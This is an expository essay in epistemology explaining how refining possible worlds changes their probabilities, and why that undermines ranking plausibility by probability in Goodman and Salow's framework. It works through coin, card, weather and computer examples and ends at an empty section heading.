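# Why the probability of a possible world depends on how finely worlds are individuated, and what this means for probabilistic accounts of plausibility

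## What are possible worlds, partitions and plausibility orderings?

One of the oldest problems in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, is how people can reasonably believe more than their evidence entails. A traveller believes that her train will run tomorrow. A man who has just weighed himself believes that he weighs roughly what the scale displayed. The evidence supports these beliefs, but they could still turn out false. Philosophers call such beliefs inductive.

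Many theories of inductive belief start by ranking possibilities by how plausible they are, given a person's evidence. The person may disregard possibilities that rank far enough down. A natural proposal is that one possibility is more plausible than another just when it is more probable. *Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2021) raises two objections to this proposal before defending a more complicated one. Both objections depend on how finely a theorist divides up the possibilities, so this section first explains how that is done.

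### Worlds and propositions

A possible world, or state, is a way things could be, specified in as much detail as the model in use distinguishes. For example, someone is about to flip a bent coin twice. An observer, Ida, knows that the coin lands heads nine times in ten and that the first flip doesn't affect the second. The four possible worlds are HH, HT, TH and TT, where the first letter stands for the first flip.

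A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. "The first flip lands heads" is the set {HH, HT}, and "at least one flip lands heads" is {HH, HT, TH}. The conjunction of two propositions is the set of worlds they share. One proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second, so {HH, HT} entails {HH, HT, TH}. A contradiction is the empty set, because it is true in no world.

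Possible worlds can be complete or restricted to a few features. Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, uses "scenarios", which are maximally specific ways things might be. A scenario settles how a coin lands and also whether there is life on Jupiter. The worlds in a working model specify much less. Saul Kripke illustrated this in *Naming and Necessity* with a school exercise about two dice. The dice can land in thirty-six ways, and these thirty-six states are literally possible worlds, provided that one ignores everything except the dice and the numbers they show. Kripke added that the "sample space" of probability theory is just such a space of worlds. In practice, he thought, philosophers don't need to describe a complete alternative history and can use a "miniworld" restricted to the features that matter for the problem.

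Even for two dice, the number of worlds depends on what the theorist chooses to record. Kripke counts thirty-six because he treats a six on die A with a five on die B as a different state from a five on A with a six on B. If he recorded only which numbers came up, he would count twenty-one. Similarly, a model of Ida's coin that records only the number of heads has three worlds instead of four. We also can't determine the count from the sentences available for describing the dice alone. Bianchi (2010), in *Dicing with Saul Kripke*, calculated that a simple formal language for the two dice and their six faces allows 4,096 logically consistent descriptions. All but thirty-six of them have some die showing several faces at once or none at all, and ruling those out requires knowing what a die is.

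### Questions as partitions

A partition is a division of the worlds into cells that do not overlap and that together cover all of them. Philosophers and linguists often model a question as a partition whose cells are its complete answers. A proposition made up of several cells is a partial answer. The four worlds of the coin example give rise to many questions, among them these:

| Question | Cells |
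|---|---|
| How exactly do the flips land? | {HH}, {HT}, {TH}, {TT} |
| How many heads are there? | {HH}, {HT, TH}, {TT} |
| Do the two flips match? | {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} |
| How does the first flip land? | {HH, HT}, {TH, TT} |

Splitting a partition's cells gives a finer partition, called a refinement, and merging cells gives a coarser one. "How many heads are there?" refines "Do the two flips match?", since anybody who knows the number of heads can work out whether the flips match. Shan and ten Cate give an everyday example in *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically*, where a complete answer to "Who is going to the party?" also settles "Is John going to the party?". Sometimes neither question refines the other, as with "How many heads are there?" and "How did the first flip land?". Someone who knows only that there was exactly one head can't tell how the first flip landed, nor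 does the result of the first flip determine the number of heads.

A refinement is even if it divides the probability of every cell in the same proportions, and uneven otherwise. Suppose we also distinguish worlds by whether a second, unrelated fair coin lands heads. This refinement is even, because it splits each of the four worlds into two equally probable halves. The step from "How many heads are there?" to the exact outcome is uneven, because it splits only the one-head cell.

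The worlds of a model are cells of a partition of some finer space of possibilities. In Ida's model, HT includes both the case in which the coin rolls off the table and the case in which it does not, along with indefinitely many other cases the model does not distinguish. A more detailed model would treat HT as a proposition containing many worlds, and a still more detailed one could split those worlds again.

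How possibilities are grouped affects how they compare. *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević, 2025) describes an urn with 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. Asked for the colour of a marble drawn at random, a sensible person guesses blue, the most probable of the four answers. Asked whether the marble is blue or not, the same person says that it is not, since that answer has a probability of 55 per cent. The urn and the evidence are the same in both cases, but the second question merges the green, red and yellow cells of the first into one.

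### Probability given the evidence

A probability distribution assigns each world a number that is zero or more, and these numbers add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. For Ida's coin, HH has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, HT and TH have 0.09 each, and TT has 0.01. The proposition that the first flip lands heads is true in HH and HT, so its probability is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

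Evidence is also a set of worlds: those compatible with everything the agent has to go on. To find the probability of a proposition p given evidence E, one takes the probability of the worlds that p and E share and divides it by the probability of E:

P(p | E) = P(p and E) / P(E)

Suppose Ida learns that at least one flip landed tails. This rules out HH, and the three remaining worlds had a combined probability of 0.19. Dividing their probabilities by 0.19 gives HT and TH about 0.474 each and TT about 0.053. HT is still nine times as probable as TT. This procedure is called conditioning. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, the computer scientists Friedman and Halpern regard it as a minimal change because it takes in the new information and preserves the relative probabilities of everything consistent with it. A proposition's probability given the agent's evidence is called its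 evidential probability.

### From a plausibility ordering to belief

A plausibility ordering ranks worlds by how plausible they are given the evidence. In Ida's case, a natural ordering ranks worlds with fewer tails higher, with HH at the top, HT and TH tied below it, and TT at the bottom. Friedman and Halpern describe a standard way of deriving beliefs from such an ordering, in which an agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds. Ida would then believe that both flips land heads.

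That may be the right result for some attitudes. Goodman, in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, proposes roughly this rule for what people *think*, in the weak sense in which a tennis fan can think that Djokovic will win Wimbledon while giving him no more than a 25 per cent chance. The rule allows too much for the more committed kind of belief that aims at knowledge. Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, imagine Bjorn, who steps on a cheap digital scale that reads 175.4 pounds. For simplicity, they ignore every difference between possibilities except his weight, and they rank a possibility lower the further his weight is from the reading. The single most plausible world is then the one in which he weighs exactly 175.4 pounds, but he isn't justified in believing anything so precise.

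Their remedy is a second relation alongside the first. Besides being at least as plausible as another world, a world may be *sufficiently* more plausible, meaning that the gap is large enough to matter for belief. The two relations have to fit together. A world that is sufficiently more plausible than another is also at least as plausible as it. And if a first world is at least as plausible as a second, the second sufficiently more plausible than a third, and the third at least as plausible as a fourth, then the first is sufficiently more plausible than the fourth. The rule for belief has two steps:

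1. Discard every world that is sufficiently less plausible than some other world compatible with the evidence.
2. Believe whatever holds in all the worlds that remain.

In their talk slides, *Normality and Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) describe the key innovation as keeping open worlds that are somewhat below the top of the ordering. If a gap of one pound is large enough to matter, Bjorn discards the worlds in which the scale is off by a pound or more and believes that he weighs between 174.4 and 176.4 pounds.

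Suppose that, for Ida, a gap of two ranks is sufficient and a gap of one rank is not. HH is then sufficiently more plausible than TT, so she discards TT. She keeps HT and TH, because no world is more than one rank above them. She therefore believes that at least one flip lands heads, which her evidence does not entail, but has no belief about whether both do. Now suppose she learns that at least one flip landed tails, and the ranking of the remaining worlds stays the same. Her new evidence rules out HH, the only world far enough above TT to justify discarding it. She therefore considers TT possible again, and believes nothing beyond her new evidence.

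(In their formal definitions, Goodman and Salow take a world to be a pair: a state of the coin, say, together with the agent's evidence about it. Only comparisons between worlds with the same evidence affect belief, so one can think of the ordering as a ranking of states given the evidence.)

Beliefs formed by this rule have two attractive properties. The first is closure, which means that the agent believes whatever follows logically from her beliefs taken together. Write B for the set of worlds that remain after the discarding. The agent believes a proposition exactly when it contains all of B. However many propositions contain all of B, their overlap does too, and so does any larger set that contains the overlap.

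The second property is consistency, which only requires that B contain at least one world. We can start at any world compatible with the evidence and, as long as another compatible world is sufficiently more plausible, move to that one. Each move goes up the ordering, so we never return to a world already visited. With finitely many worlds the process must therefore stop, and it stops at a world that the rule does not discard. For infinite cases, Goodman and Salow add a condition that rules out infinite sequences of such moves.

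Not every account of belief satisfies closure. Suppose Ida instead believed exactly those propositions with a probability of at least 0.85. She would believe that the first flip lands heads (0.9) and that the second does (0.9), but not that both do (0.81). Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against such an account. In the preface paradox, published by the logician David Makinson in 1965, an author is confident of each claim in her book yet not confident that the book is free of error. Her attitude looks reasonable, but it violates closure. Closure also implies that people believe every remote consequence of what they believe, which no actual person does. Goodman and Salow concede the corresponding point about knowledge and treat it as an idealisation.

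### Why define plausibility by probability?

Ida's ordering was stipulated. Ranking the worlds by the number of tails seems sensible, but nothing said so far explains why that ranking is correct, or why a gap of two ranks should matter when a gap of one does not. The relation's name doesn't explain this either. Much of this literature calls the relation "normality" rather than "plausibility". Goodman and Salow follow this custom mostly out of deference, and allow in *Belief revision normalized* that "plausibility" would arguably have been the more natural word.

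One option is to leave the plausibility ordering unexplained. Goodman and Salow mostly do this in *Epistemology Normalized*, where they treat the ordering as whatever relation plays the right part in a theory of inductive knowledge, much as the philosopher David Lewis understood similarity between worlds through its part in his theory of counterfactuals. This approach is respectable, but it gives a theorist no independent way to rank worlds. To work out what Ida should believe, the theorist must first rank her worlds, and may well rely on the judgements about belief that the ranking was supposed to explain.

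Probability would give us an independent way to understand plausibility. It has precise axioms and an established rule for updating on new evidence. Goodman and Salow observe that even philosophers who doubt that inductive knowledge is possible typically accept talk of evidence and probability. In Ida's case, the probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 put her four worlds in exactly the order that seemed natural. One could generalise from this case and hold that one world is at least as plausible as another just when it is at least as probable given the evidence.

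Goodman and Salow call this idea initially attractive but reject it for two reasons. First, the probability of a world depends on how finely the model individuates worlds, and intuitively this choice should make no difference to what an agent knows or believes. Second, natural ways of individuating worlds often make them all equally probable. No world is then less plausible than any other, so the agent can believe only what her evidence entails.

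## How does describing worlds in more detail change their probabilities?

Ida's model of her two flips does not record whether the bent coin rolls off the table. Suppose she adds this detail, and that the coin rolls off one time in three when the flips land heads and then tails. She then replaces HT, which had a probability of 0.09, with a world where the coin rolls off, which has a probability of 0.03, and a world where it doesn't, which has a probability of 0.06. Each is less probable than HT was, but the proposition that the flips land heads and then tails is true in both, so its probability is still 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09.

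The same holds for any refinement, because probability is additive. If a refinement splits a world w into parts w₁, …, wₖ, then

P(w) = P(w₁) + … + P(wₖ)

A proposition in the old model is a set of old worlds, and in the new model it is the set of all the parts into which those worlds are divided. The probabilities of the parts add up to the old total, so refinement doesn't change the probability of any old proposition. But no part can be more probable than the old world it belongs to, and if at least two parts of an old world have nonzero probability, every part of that world is less probable than the whole.

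Probability theory handles these changes without difficulty. They matter only to someone who wants to compare individual worlds, and how much they matter depends on how the new detail divides the old worlds.

### Even refinements

The mildest case is the independent fair coin, which splits each of Ida's worlds into two equally probable ones. Each HH world now has a probability of 0.405, each HT or TH world 0.045, and each TT world 0.005. These are half the original probabilities, so the worlds' ranking is unchanged, and an HH world is still nine times as probable as an HT world.

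Many details that a modeller might add are independent in this way, or close to it. In *Belief Revision from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2023) give the example of where on the table a coin lands, which plausibly has no bearing on how many flips it takes to get heads. In the case of Bjorn and his bathroom scale, they mention the font of the scale's display.

Adding a detail can change the order of the worlds' probabilities even if the detail is independent of the flips. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody next door sneezes during the flips, whatever the coin does. The world in which both flips land heads and somebody sneezes has a probability of 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.0405, while the world in which they land HT and nobody sneezes has a probability of 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.0855, more than twice as much. An even refinement preserves the ratios between worlds that match in the added detail,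 so HH with a sneeze is still nine times as probable as HT with a sneeze. It preserves the whole order only if the alternatives it adds are equally probable, as with the fair coin.

### Uneven refinements

A forecaster's evidence makes it 70 per cent probable that it will rain tomorrow. If she distinguishes only two worlds, rain and no rain, the rain world is more probable. If she then divides the rain world by amount of rainfall into two equally probable worlds, each has a probability of 0.35, still more than the dry world's 0.3. If she divides it into three equally probable worlds instead, each has a probability of about 0.233, and the dry world becomes the most probable.

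It is easy to see why this always happens eventually. Let A be more probable than B, let B have some positive probability, and split A into n equal parts while leaving B whole. Each part of A has a probability of P(A)/n. This is less than P(B) exactly when

n > P(A)/P(B)

The ratio on the right is finite, so some n exceeds it. For the forecaster, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so three bands are enough. In Ida's original model, HH is 81 times as probable as TT, so she would have to split HH into at least 82 equal parts to make each part less probable than TT.

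Using equal parts keeps the proof short, but whether the ranking reverses depends on the size of the largest part. If the forecaster's bands are light rain at 0.5, moderate rain at 0.15 and heavy rain at 0.05, the light-rain world is still more probable than the dry one, at 0.3. This would remain true even if she split a hundred tiny parts off the light-rain world. A reversal can also be undone. If she goes back to her three equal bands and then splits the dry world into two equally probable halves, clear and overcast, each half has a probability of 0.15 and the rain worlds are again the most probable.

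It may look as though she is cheating, by describing one possibility in more detail than its rival. But she need not single out rain for special treatment. She can ask "How much rain will fall?" of every world alike, and the dry world will still stay whole, since there is only one way for no rain to fall. Goodman and Salow have a case in which the unevenness arises just as innocently. A player holds a deck of cards which is either fair, with 52 different cards, or a trick deck of 52 Aces of Spades. Her evidence makes it 90 per cent probable that the deck is fair, and she is about to draw a card. Here are three ways to model her situation:

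| What the worlds record | Probabilities of the worlds |
|---|---|
| Whether the deck is fair | Fair: 0.9; trick: 0.1 |
| Whether the deck is fair, and whether she draws an Ace of Spades | Fair, another card: about 0.883; trick: 0.1; fair, Ace of Spades: about 0.017 |
| Whether the deck is fair, and which card she draws | Trick: 0.1; each of the 52 fair worlds: about 0.017 |

In the first two models, the most probable world is one with a fair deck. In the third, it is the world with the trick deck, which is nearly six times as probable as any other. This is because recording the card splits the fair world into 52 worlds but leaves the trick world as one, since a trick deck can produce only one card. The original ratio was nine to one, so a fair deck of just ten different cards would have been enough to reverse the ranking. The example of a computer that displays a random number if it turns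 on has the same structure, but the world in which it turns on splits into many more worlds.

### A reversal without new evidence

The player knows the same things in every row of the table, and only what the modeller chose to write down changes. She knew from the start that the cards in a fair deck differ from one another, and the probability that her deck is fair is 0.9 in all three models.

Learning something has a different effect from refinement. Suppose she draws a card and it is an Ace of Spades. This rules out 51 of the 52 fair worlds. The remaining fair world had a probability of about 0.017 and the trick world 0.1, so after conditioning, the probability of the trick deck is about 0.85, and the probability that the deck is fair has dropped from 0.9 to about 0.15. The ratio between the two worlds' probabilities is the same as before the draw. Refinement, by contrast, left the probability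 that the deck is fair at 0.9 but changed how the trick world compared with its most probable rival.

How the alternatives are divided does seem to influence people. *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (1998) reports experiments with scenarios such as a raffle in which the participant holds three of the ten tickets. Seven other people hold one ticket each in one version, and a single person holds all seven in the other. Participants' numerical estimates of their chances were largely the same in both versions, but the distribution affected how certain they felt when they did not have to give a number, how concerned they were, and what they chose to do. The two versions are different raffles, not two descriptions of one, so this is not a case of refinement. Still, the participant's winning is the most probable outcome when there are seven rivals, at 0.3 against 0.1 for each of the others, but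 the less probable of two when there is one rival, at 0.3 against 0.7. That may be part of why ranking single outcomes seems natural, though participants' estimates suggest that they did not think their chance of winning had changed.

### Is there a point at which the detail runs out?

These reversals would be less worrying if there were a natural level of detail at which to stop, because a theorist could then rank the worlds at that level and disregard the other models. Decision theory is one place to look for such a level, since theorists can't apply it without specifying states of the world.

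In the statistician Leonard Savage's classic 1954 theory, an agent chooses between acts whose consequences depend on which state obtains. *On rereading Savage* (2021) calls a state "a description sufficient to compute the consequences of each act". Such a description can be very coarse. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* notes that states can be more or less fine-grained, and gives rain tomorrow as a typical example.

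But different choices can require different amounts of detail. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may only need to distinguish rain from no rain, while a gardener deciding how long to run the sprinklers needs to know how much rain will fall. With the forecaster's probabilities and her three equal bands, the most probable state is rain for the umbrella carrier and no rain for the gardener. It would be odd if this made them disagree about which weather was more plausible, since they have the same evidence.

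This is not a problem for Savage's theory. The value of an act is its expected utility, found by multiplying the probability of each state by the value of the act's consequence in that state and adding up the results. If all three bands of rain have the same consequence for the umbrella carrier, splitting rain into bands replaces one term in the sum with three terms that add up to it, so his best choice stays the same. A theory of plausibility that compares worlds one at a time doesn't add up their probabilities in this way, so splitting a world can change how it compares with others.

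As *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) explains, one of Savage's axioms also implies that the agent can partition the states into events so unlikely that changing the payoff on any one of them would not alter her preferences. The resulting probability measure is nonatomic, which means roughly that any event with positive probability has a part with a smaller positive probability. A single state has no smaller parts, so its probability must be zero.

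Ida's case shows how a ranking can disappear in this way. If she records more flips of the independent fair coin, each flip refines the worlds evenly, halving the probability of every world. After thirty extra flips, each HH world has a probability of less than one in a billion, but it is still 81 times as probable as a TT world that matches it in the extra flips. This ratio holds after any finite number of flips. If worlds record an endless sequence of flips, however, the probability of an HH world is at most 0.81/2ⁿ for every n, so it must be zero. The probability of a TT world is zero for the same reason, so the ranking is lost in the limit.

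The proposition that the bent coin lands heads twice still has a probability of 0.81. There is no contradiction here, because that proposition now contains uncountably many worlds, more than one could list even in an infinite list, and additivity does not extend to sums over so many. Nor does one need an endless series of coin flips to get this result. Goodman and Salow point out that the probability that Bjorn weighs exactly a given number of pounds is arguably zero, whatever the number. (Statisticians compare such possibilities by probability density instead.)

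### Are worlds maximally specific by definition?

A defender of the simple proposal might object that this confuses worlds with models of them. If worlds are complete, as Chalmers's scenarios are, then only the finest level of detail is correct. On this view, the two-world model of the weather is not a model of possible worlds, so we need not accept its ranking.

One answer is that nobody assigns probabilities to complete worlds. The forecaster did not reach her 0.7 for rain by adding up the probabilities of complete histories of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* says that total possibilities specify "an infinity of obscure and uninteresting details" and, like Kripke, restricts worlds to the features that matter in the context. According to *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), Savage himself called the assumption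 of an exhaustive list of events "preposterous". This answer isn't decisive, because evidence might support a probability for a complete world even if nobody has worked it out.

In *The Probability of the Possible*, Wilburn (2014) examines philosopher Peter van Inwagen's attempt to explain why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argued that there are infinitely many possible worlds, that all of them are equally probable, and that at most one contains no concrete things, so it is as improbable as anything can be that nothing concrete exists. Neil Manson objected that infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. He is right if the worlds are countable, because zeros add up to zero and any positive number, repeated forever, adds up to infinity. If there are uncountably many worlds, each can consistently have a probability of zero, but then they all tie and their probabilities can't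 be used to rank them.

Wilburn also argues that van Inwagen individuates worlds in two different ways. There is only one empty world if worlds differ only in the concrete things they contain. But van Inwagen's case for equal probabilities assumes that worlds include everything, which on Wilburn's view includes their laws of nature. Two empty worlds could then have different laws, and there would be infinitely many empty worlds. So even someone who holds that worlds are complete must decide which differences make two worlds distinct.

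Even if complete worlds have definite, unequal probabilities, their ranking would depend on details irrelevant to the belief in question. In the encyclopedia's example, Sophia wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna and does not care whether the mayor is left- or right-handed. Suppose her evidence gives one candidate a 52 per cent chance and the other 48. She knows that the second candidate is right-handed and thinks it 90 per cent probable that the first is. If we also distinguish worlds by the winner's handedness, the first candidate's victory splits into two worlds, with probabilities of 0.468 and 0.052. Both are less probable than the single world in which the second candidate wins, so the favourite no longer wins in the most probable world, only because Sophia is unsure of that candidate's handedness.

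Complete worlds would contain countless details of this kind, and more of them where more happens. Goodman and Salow illustrate the effect with someone who draws balls from a bag without knowing how many draws there will be. In their example, any number of draws from one to ten is equally probable, and each ball drawn is equally likely to be red or black. A world with one draw of a particular colour has a probability of 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. A world with a particular sequence of ten colours has a probability of 0.1 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.0001. Each one-draw world is therefore 512 times as probable as each ten-draw world, although the evidence does not favour one draw over ten.

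## What goes wrong if the more probable world counts as the more plausible one?

In Ida's case, it was simply stipulated that a gap of two ranks matters for belief and a gap of one does not. In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow show that probability can supply both the ranking and the standard for which gaps matter.

### The theory and its belief rule

The theory needs a threshold t, greater than 0 and no greater than 1. One world counts as at least as plausible as another just when it is at least as probable given the evidence. The agent then believes whatever holds throughout the smallest set of worlds that

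1. contains the most probable worlds,
2. contains every world at least as probable as any world it contains, and
3. has a total probability of at least t.

To find this set, one adds up the probabilities of the worlds, from the top of the ranking down, until the total reaches t. The second condition requires worlds of equal probability to go in together. With t = 0.95, Ida starts with HH, whose probability is only 0.81. HT and TH tie for second place, so she adds both, which brings the total to 0.99. This leaves out TT, so she believes that at least one flip lands heads.

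There is never more than one smallest set. Suppose two sets both satisfied the second condition and each contained a world that the other lacked. One of these two worlds would be at least as probable as the other, so by the second condition it would have to belong to both sets after all. Of any two such sets, then, one contains the other. It follows that a world w stays in exactly when the worlds above it don't reach the threshold on their own:

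P(worlds more probable than w | E) < t

This is a special case of the earlier two-step rule, in which a person discards every world that is sufficiently less plausible than some other. Let τ(w) be the probability, given the evidence, of all the worlds that are no more probable than w. Goodman and Salow call this number the world's typicality. A world w is sufficiently more plausible than a world v just when

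1 − τ(v)/τ(w) ≥ t

The left-hand side is the probability that things are more plausible than they are in v, given that they are no more plausible than they are in w. For Ida, HH has a typicality of 1, HT and TH have 0.19 each, and TT has 0.01. The formula gives 0.81 for HH over HT, about 0.947 for HT over TT, and 0.99 for HH over TT. At t = 0.95 only the last gap is large enough, so a difference of two ranks matters but a difference of one does not. This was stipulated earlier, and it now follows from the probabilities and the threshold. They also explain why TT is no longer ruled out once Ida learns that at least one flip landed tails, since HT and TH then have a combined probability of about 0.947, just short of 0.95.

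This result depends on the threshold. At t = 0.9, the gap between HT and TT would already be large enough for Ida to keep disregarding TT after learning about the tails.

Goodman and Salow point out that this rule is equivalent to one John Cantwell and Hans Rott proposed in 2019. In *Aggregating Credences into a Belief*, Wang (2022) calls a non-empty set of worlds "coherent" if, whenever it contains a world, it also contains every world at least as probable. In these terms, the agent's beliefs correspond to the smallest coherent set whose probability reaches the threshold.

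The agent's beliefs are consistent and satisfy closure, like all beliefs formed by the two-step rule. Everything she believes also has a probability of at least t, since it is true in every world of a set whose probability is at least t. But she does not believe everything that has a probability of at least t. At t = 0.85 Ida's set is still {HH, HT, TH}, so she does not believe that the first flip lands heads, although this has a probability of 0.9. She thereby avoids believing of each flip that it lands heads without believing that both do.

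### Flipping for heads

The theory works well for a case that Cian Dorr, Jeremy Goodman and John Hawthorne introduced in 2014. Someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. An observer who knows this wonders how many flips it will take. She distinguishes worlds only by the number of flips, so the world with n flips has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. On this theory, the most plausible world is the one with a single flip, followed by the one with two.

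The first n worlds have a total probability of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 0.984 for six flips and 0.992 for seven. With t = 0.99, she therefore believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips, and nothing stronger. Her evidence does not entail this, because the coin could land tails a thousand times in a row. But the belief is modest, and hard to give up without giving up most beliefs about the future.

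Suppose the first flip lands tails. This rules out world 1 and doubles the probability of every other world, so the calculation starts again from world 2. She stops believing that the coin will land heads by the seventh flip, and believes only that it will do so by the eighth. She has dropped a belief even though what she saw was compatible with everything she believed. Standard theories of belief revision prohibit this, but Goodman and Salow think it is "exactly the right prediction". Since the flips are independent, the prospects for the next seven flips are the same as those for the first seven were at the start.

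The result is stranger in a variant where the observer does not watch the flips and someone tells her afterwards that there were at most seven. She already believed this, but given the new evidence, the probability of at most six flips is 126/127, or about 0.992, so she now believes that too. Goodman and Salow explain in their slides that the discovery turns an inductive belief into evidence, which frees up "inductive resources" for further beliefs. The process stops before she is certain of the outcome. If someone then tells her that there were at most six flips, the probability of at most five is 62/63, or about 0.984, and she gains no further belief about an upper limit.

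This may seem odd, but it has nothing to do with how finely she individuates worlds. For a simple chance process with one natural set of outcomes, she has substantial beliefs according to the theory, all very probable.

### The computer and its number

Ranking worlds by probability goes wrong when some possibilities are specified in more detail than others. Goodman and Salow imagine someone with very strong evidence that her computer works. The probability that it will turn on is 0.99999, and if it does, it will display a random ten-digit number. There are ten billion such numbers, including those that begin with zero, so each world in which the computer turns on has a probability of just under 10⁻¹⁰. The one world in which the screen stays blank has a probability of 10⁻⁵, about 100,000 times that of any other world, so it counts as the most plausible.

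Under the belief rule with t = 0.99, the blank-screen world goes in first and contributes a probability of 0.00001. The other ten billion worlds tie, so they all go in together. The resulting set contains every world compatible with the evidence, so the owner may believe only what her evidence entails. She is therefore not permitted to believe that her computer will turn on.

She doesn't believe that it is broken either. The set includes all the worlds in which the computer turns on, so the theory predicts that she suspends judgement. (Isaac Levi, and later Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly, proposed rules under which she would believe that it is broken. Ian Hacking raised a similar case against Levi in 1967.) Suspending judgement is the milder error, but still an error, because a person with this much evidence may surely expect her computer to start.

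The length of the number makes all the difference:

| Digits recorded | Worlds in which it turns on | Probability of each | May she believe that it will turn on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.99999 | Yes |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.000099999 | Yes |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.0000099999 | No |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | just under 0.0000000001 | No |

With four digits, each world in which the computer turns on is about ten times as probable as the blank-screen world. These worlds are added first, and their total probability of 0.99999 exceeds the threshold, so the blank-screen world is left out. With five digits, each world in which the computer turns on is less probable than the blank-screen world by one part in 100,000. This small difference is enough for the blank-screen world to be added first, so the belief that the computer turns on is lost.

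More generally, let f be the probability that the computer fails and N the number of numbers it might display. Each world in which it turns on has a probability of (1 − f)/N, which is greater than f exactly when

f < 1/(N + 1)

A five-digit display therefore requires a failure probability below 1 in 100,001, so the owner's, at 1 in 100,000, is slightly too high. A ten-digit display requires one below about 1 in ten billion. Hardly anyone has evidence that a computer is that reliable, and people expect a computer to start without first asking how many digits it displays.

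The owner's model has to distinguish worlds by the number, even though the number has no bearing on whether the computer turns on. If it does turn on, she will see the number, and a model must be able to represent what she may learn. Evidence is a set of worlds, so a model that does not distinguish the numbers contains no set corresponding to the evidence that the screen displays 4481920375. Goodman and Salow think the difficulty arises because a model fine enough to represent the agent's possible evidence may be too detailed to preserve the beliefs that ordinary people have. A realistic model would also need much more detail than a ten-digit number. Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, calculate that representing a million logically independent beliefs would take roughly 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ worlds.

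She could also split the blank-screen world by recording why the computer failed. With a ten-digit number, this would work only if the computer could fail in more than 100,000 equally probable ways. Her belief that the computer will turn on would then depend on how many faults she can tell apart, which is no more relevant than the length of the number.

Detail can also change a person's beliefs without removing all of them. Consider the card player whose deck is fair with a probability of 0.9, and let t = 0.9. If her worlds record only whether the deck is fair, she believes that it is. If they also record whether she draws an Ace of Spades, the most probable world is the one with a fair deck and another card, but its probability is only about 0.883, which is below the threshold. Adding the next most probable world, the one with the trick deck, brings the total to about 0.983, which is enough.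 She no longer believes that her deck is fair, but she now believes that if she draws an Ace of Spades, it is a trick deck. If her worlds record exactly which card she draws, the trick-deck world comes first and all fifty-two fair-deck worlds tie below it, so she believes nothing beyond her evidence, which is the same in all three models.

### A hundred fair flips

The theory ranks the worlds badly in the computer's case, and in other cases it doesn't rank them at all. If the coin flipper instead flips his fair coin exactly 100 times whatever happens, a world is a sequence of 100 results. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such worlds, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and all of them are equally probable. Every world is therefore among the most probable, so the first condition of the belief rule already puts all of them into the set. This happens for any t above zero, so the observer is not allowed to believe anything about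 the outcome, not even that the coin will land tails at least once.

She has also lost her belief that the coin will land heads at least once in the first seven flips, although the probability of this is still 127/128. Under the theory, she could believe it when the flipper was going to stop at the first heads, but she can't now that he will keep flipping regardless, even though the later flips have no influence on the earlier ones. Goodman and Salow, discussing draws from a bag, compare this kind of dependence to the way classical significance tests depend on the stopping rule, the experimenter's plan for when to stop collecting data.

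The probabilities themselves are highly informative. The coin lands heads between 40 and 60 times with probability about 0.965, between 30 and 70 times with probability above 0.9999, and 100 times with probability about 8 × 10⁻³¹. These figures differ so much because about 10²⁹ sequences contain exactly 50 heads and only one contains 100. When all worlds are equally probable, the probability of a proposition depends only on how many worlds it contains, and a ranking of single worlds omits that number.

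Low probabilities do not prevent worlds from supporting a belief if those probabilities are unequal. Goodman and Salow also consider a 100-sided die that someone rolls until it lands on 1. The most probable world, in which this takes one roll, has a probability of only 0.01. But each further roll makes a world slightly less probable, and at t = 0.9 these differences are enough to support the belief that there will be at most 230 rolls.

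No real coin is perfectly fair, but giving the coin a slight bias doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the observer knows that the coin lands heads with a probability of 0.51. A sequence is then more probable the more heads it contains, so sequences with different numbers of heads no longer tie, and the sequence of 100 heads ranks highest. At t = 0.95 she believes that there will be at least 43 heads, but she has no belief about an upper limit. She can't rule out even 100 heads, whose probability is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. If the coin instead lands heads with a probability of 0.49, she believes that there will be at most 57 heads and can't rule out 100 tails. A tiny bias therefore has a large effect on what she may believe, and in both cases she fails to believe the obvious thing, that the number of heads will be near fifty.

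A sceptic about induction could accept the original result and say that we should have no beliefs about how 100 fair flips will turn out. Ties do give the right answer in some cases, such as a fair lottery that exactly one ticket will win. On this theory, an observer doesn't believe of any given ticket that it will lose. If she believed this of every ticket, she would have to believe, by closure, that no ticket will win. But a lottery with 2¹⁰⁰ tickets has the same structure as the 100 flips. If only worlds and their probabilities matter, "the coin will land tails at least once" has to be treated like "ticket number 1 will lose". Anyone who finds the first belief reasonable and the second unreasonable must explain the difference in some other way. Goodman and Salow eventually appeal to the question at issue, and rank answers such as "fifty heads" instead of single sequences.

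The sceptic also can't rely on detail to produce suspension of judgement in general, because, as Goodman and Salow observe, it often produces counterintuitive beliefs instead. Suppose again that someone will draw between one and ten balls from a bag, with each number of draws equally probable and each ball equally likely to be red or black. Worlds with fewer draws are more probable, because they record fewer colours. At t = 0.9, the person drawing may believe that she will make at most nine draws, but not that she will make at least two. Both propositions have a probability of 0.9, and no sceptical principle would allow one belief and prohibit the other.

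### Uneven detail and ties

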